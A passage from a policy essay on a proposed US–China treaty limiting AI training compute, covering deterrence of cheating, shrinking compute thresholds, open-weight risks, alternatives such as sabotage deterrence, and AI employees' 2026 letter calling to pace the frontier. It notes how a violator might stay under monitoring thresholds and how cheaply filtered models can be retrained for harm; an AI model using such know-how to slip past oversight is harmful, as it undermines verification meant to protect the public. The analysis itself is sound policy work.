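Gan also finds that deterrence is harder between near equals. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips may therefore make a treaty easier to keep, although it also makes Beijing less willing to sign one.

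The simple model also equates getting caught with getting punished. After the 2015 agreement on hacking, investigators found intrusions but could rarely prove who had ordered them. A false alarm could do harm too if it led the accused country to leave the treaty.

Finally, a government that cheats undetected may still lose the race or cause a catastrophe. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider a case where winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating then makes sense only if a government is at least 74% sure of winning, since 0.74 × 1.5 × 0.9 is about 1.

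*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather have both stop than win a dangerous race. Then L is below zero, and a government would cheat only out of fear that its rival was cheating. The argument holds if both countries' leaders see the danger that way, but Bessent evidently does not, since he ranks China getting ahead above every safety risk.

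### Better training methods and published weights

A limit on computation weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the treaty would no longer stop anyone from training it. To keep up, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to begin monitoring home computers.

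Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Its technical body could also lower the limits and test new models to see whether methods were improving despite the restrictions. But the plan assumes that people do the research, and the companies now expect to automate much of it. Inspectors cannot monitor AI agents as they would human researchers, by interviewing former colleagues and checking where they work.

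Published weights are even harder to control, and the draft has no article on publishing models. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to stop people from using weights that are already public, so they try to prevent large improvements to those models. The draft would bar anyone from giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training, and would require anyone running one on many chips to do so in a monitored building.

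Both rules leave room for misuse. Retraining a model to cause harm takes very little computation. In experiments on filtered models by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, it took roughly 10¹⁹ operations by a common rule of thumb, a thousandth of the reporting threshold. Someone breaking the treaty might not need many chips either. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would monitor, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is just enough to hold one copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter.

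Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to help much in building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That warning is more pressing now, and every strong open-weight release makes it harder to act on. They also suggested that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and biological weapons, which is close to the release test the two governments could agree on much sooner.

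### The alternatives to a treaty

Someone could accept everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still not want this treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make their case. It finds that they argue much less fully for two of their steps than for the others: that a treaty is the best way to prevent catastrophe, and that governments need one now.

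One alternative to a treaty is deterrence by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. Without any agreement, each could threaten to disable the other's project by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. The main weakness is that a government might not notice a dangerous project in time without inspectors, or might start a war by misjudging how far along the project was.

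Nuclear deterrence is also a poor guide to an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits is safe as long as it can strike back, and the worse a war would be, the less anyone wants to start one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race and finds neither effect. Waiting does nothing to reduce the risk from a rival's AI, and the prospect of a worse disaster does not make either side more cautious about deploying its own. Sabotage could still work, but only before the rival finished building its AI.

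Another option is for the United States to build a decisive lead, so that it has time to be careful and doesn't need China's consent. The main weakness of this plan is that it becomes more dangerous as it succeeds, because Chinese leaders would have strong reason to sabotage the project if they believed America was about to gain permanent dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country building superintelligence would probably end up in conflict with its adversaries. The lead would also have to last long enough for American developers to learn how to control what they were building.

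A third approach is containment followed by verification. The United States would restrict China's access to chips until China was far enough behind to accept inspections, then negotiate from a stronger position. Chris McGuire's proposal to tighten chip controls while seeking limits on Chinese AI comes close to this. But containment gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to track, since tracking is feasible largely because so few companies can make them. By the time Beijing was ready to negotiate, it might have chip factories that other countries didn't know about.

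A treaty would at least give both governments a way to check their suspicions before acting on them. Its main weakness is that both governments have to want it at the same time.

### What AI company employees have asked for

Calls for a treaty have grown since MIRI published its draft. Tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, had already signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe.

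In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released an open letter, which Stan (2026) reported on in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed it and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

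The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the American government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

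The employees asked for the ability to slow down and did not mention a treaty. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development, which is stronger than what they signed. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

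Anthropic said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development as needed. Neither company had adopted a formal pause when the Center for American Progress published its report.

China may be willing to discuss something similar. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post proposing "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. CCTV also asked both sides to distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to begin by agreeing on that distinction, and to declare that research on controlling AI should be public.

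Scher and colleagues propose a similar path towards their treaty. The two countries would begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel agreed in September resembles the secure channels, but neither government has made the promise about cyberattacks.

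Work on verification tools can proceed before the two countries reach an agreement. Washington could fund Cankaya and colleagues' demonstration device without signing anything or slowing any company. The device would fit the employees' request for tools that might one day let both countries pause together. Six weeks after the employees' letter appeared, Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not.
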